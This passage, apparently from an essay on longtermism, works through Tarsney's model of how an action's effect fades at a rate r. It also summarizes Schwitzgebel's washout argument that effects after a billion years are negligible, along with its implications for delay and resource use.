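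Suppose an action raises the probability of a good condition, such as civilisation's survival, by *p*. Each year there is a probability *r* that some event makes the action irrelevant. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the action saved, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved to replace it. After *t* years the remaining difference in probability is *p*e^(−*rt*), and the value of the action is the sum of *p*e^(−*rt*)*v*(*t*) over all years, where *v*(*t*) is the value of the good condition in year *t*. The rate *r* is usually higher than the later hazard rate because it also includes events that would have repaired the loss.

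Tarsney compares two paths for *v*(*t*). If humanity stays on Earth and its population stabilizes, *v* is constant and the sum is *pv*/*r*. If people spread through space at a steady speed, *v* eventually grows with the cube of time and the sum is roughly proportional to *p*/*r*^4. A tenfold fall in *r* makes the action ten times as valuable on the first path and up to ten thousand times as valuable on the second.

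The third section gave the break-even rate with space settlement as about 1.3% a century. The rate must be much lower if humanity stays on Earth. Suppose a million dollars can either buy 10,000 years of healthy life now or raise the chance of survival by two in a hundred trillion. With eight billion people, raising the chance of survival does more good only if *r* is below about 1.6 in a million per century. This limit is proportional to *p*, so a donor who thinks safety work is a thousand times as effective can accept a rate a thousand times as high.

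Tarsney deliberately chose empirical assumptions that were unfavourable to longtermism and still got mixed results. The case for focusing on the far future looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, most of that expected value comes from tiny probabilities of enormously valuable outcomes, so the case also depends on whether one should act on such probabilities.

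When *r* is uncertain, a small chance that it is very low can account for most of the value, as with uncertainty about later risk in the third section. A comment on the forum essay *The discount rate is not zero* cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who found that the lowest plausible rate sets the average discount rate over long periods. If there is a 10% chance that effects hardly fade and a 90% chance that they fade rapidly, the far future still has about a tenth of the value it would have if they were certain to hardly fade.

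### A billion years from now

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues for the stronger claim that nobody can be justified in believing that any action available today will have more than a negligible good influence after a billion years.

Part of Schwitzgebel's case is that people can invent a plausible story for almost any conclusion. Suppose a nuclear war has a 5% chance of destroying humanity, but would frighten the survivors into lowering existential risk from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of lasting another 10,000 years would then rise from 13.3% to 14.0%. Schwitzgebel uses this example to show how little such calculations can establish about the distant future.

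He also argues that the chance of a lasting effect shrinks too quickly. In an earlier essay, which *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) quotes and criticises, he supposed that future generations would face a risk of perhaps one in 100 per century. The chance of surviving a million years would then be about 2 × 10^(−44). In the 2025 paper he grants more to his opponents. He allows a 1% chance that humanity, if it survives the next 10,000 years, nearly eliminates existential risk and locks in good values, and then only a 1% chance per million years that something undoes this. Even so, the chance that it lasts a billion years is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

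Another argument is that if the universe lasts forever, every action may have infinitely many good and bad effects, whose total is undefined. Even a small probability of this makes the expected value undefined too. This is a problem for the standard theory of expected value, but it applies just as much to a decision about malaria nets. Schwitzgebel accepts that a planner might reasonably ignore what happens after the stars have gone out, because nobody can predict it, but he asks why the same ignorance should not justify an earlier cutoff.

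The case for safety holds even if the negligibility argument is right about what happens after a billion years, as it may well be. At a 1% chance of failure per million years, the safe condition lasts 100 million years on average. A 1% chance of reaching it therefore gives an expected million years, nearly all of them within the first billion. A year's delay would lose about one part in 100 million of that future, so one percentage point of safety would justify waiting about a million years.

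A much earlier cutoff would change the result. Schwitzgebel thinks that somewhere between a thousand and a billion years from now, effects become too unpredictable to deserve any weight. If the cutoff is 10,000 years, a year's delay loses about 0.01% of the future that counts, so one percentage point of safety justifies about 100 years of delay. If the cutoff is 1,000 years, the same gain justifies about ten years. With that shorter cutoff and a risk of one in six per century, a year of risk would lose less than twice as much expected value as a year of delay, instead of millions of times as much.

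Schwitzgebel supports most of the precautions that longtermists recommend because he thinks they are probably good over a thousand years. But a planner who looks only a thousand years ahead would use resources much faster than one with no cutoff. If the hazard rate falls to one in a million a year after this century and η = 1, the planner should use about 11% of a fixed stock this century with the 1,000-year cutoff, compared with 0.011% without it.
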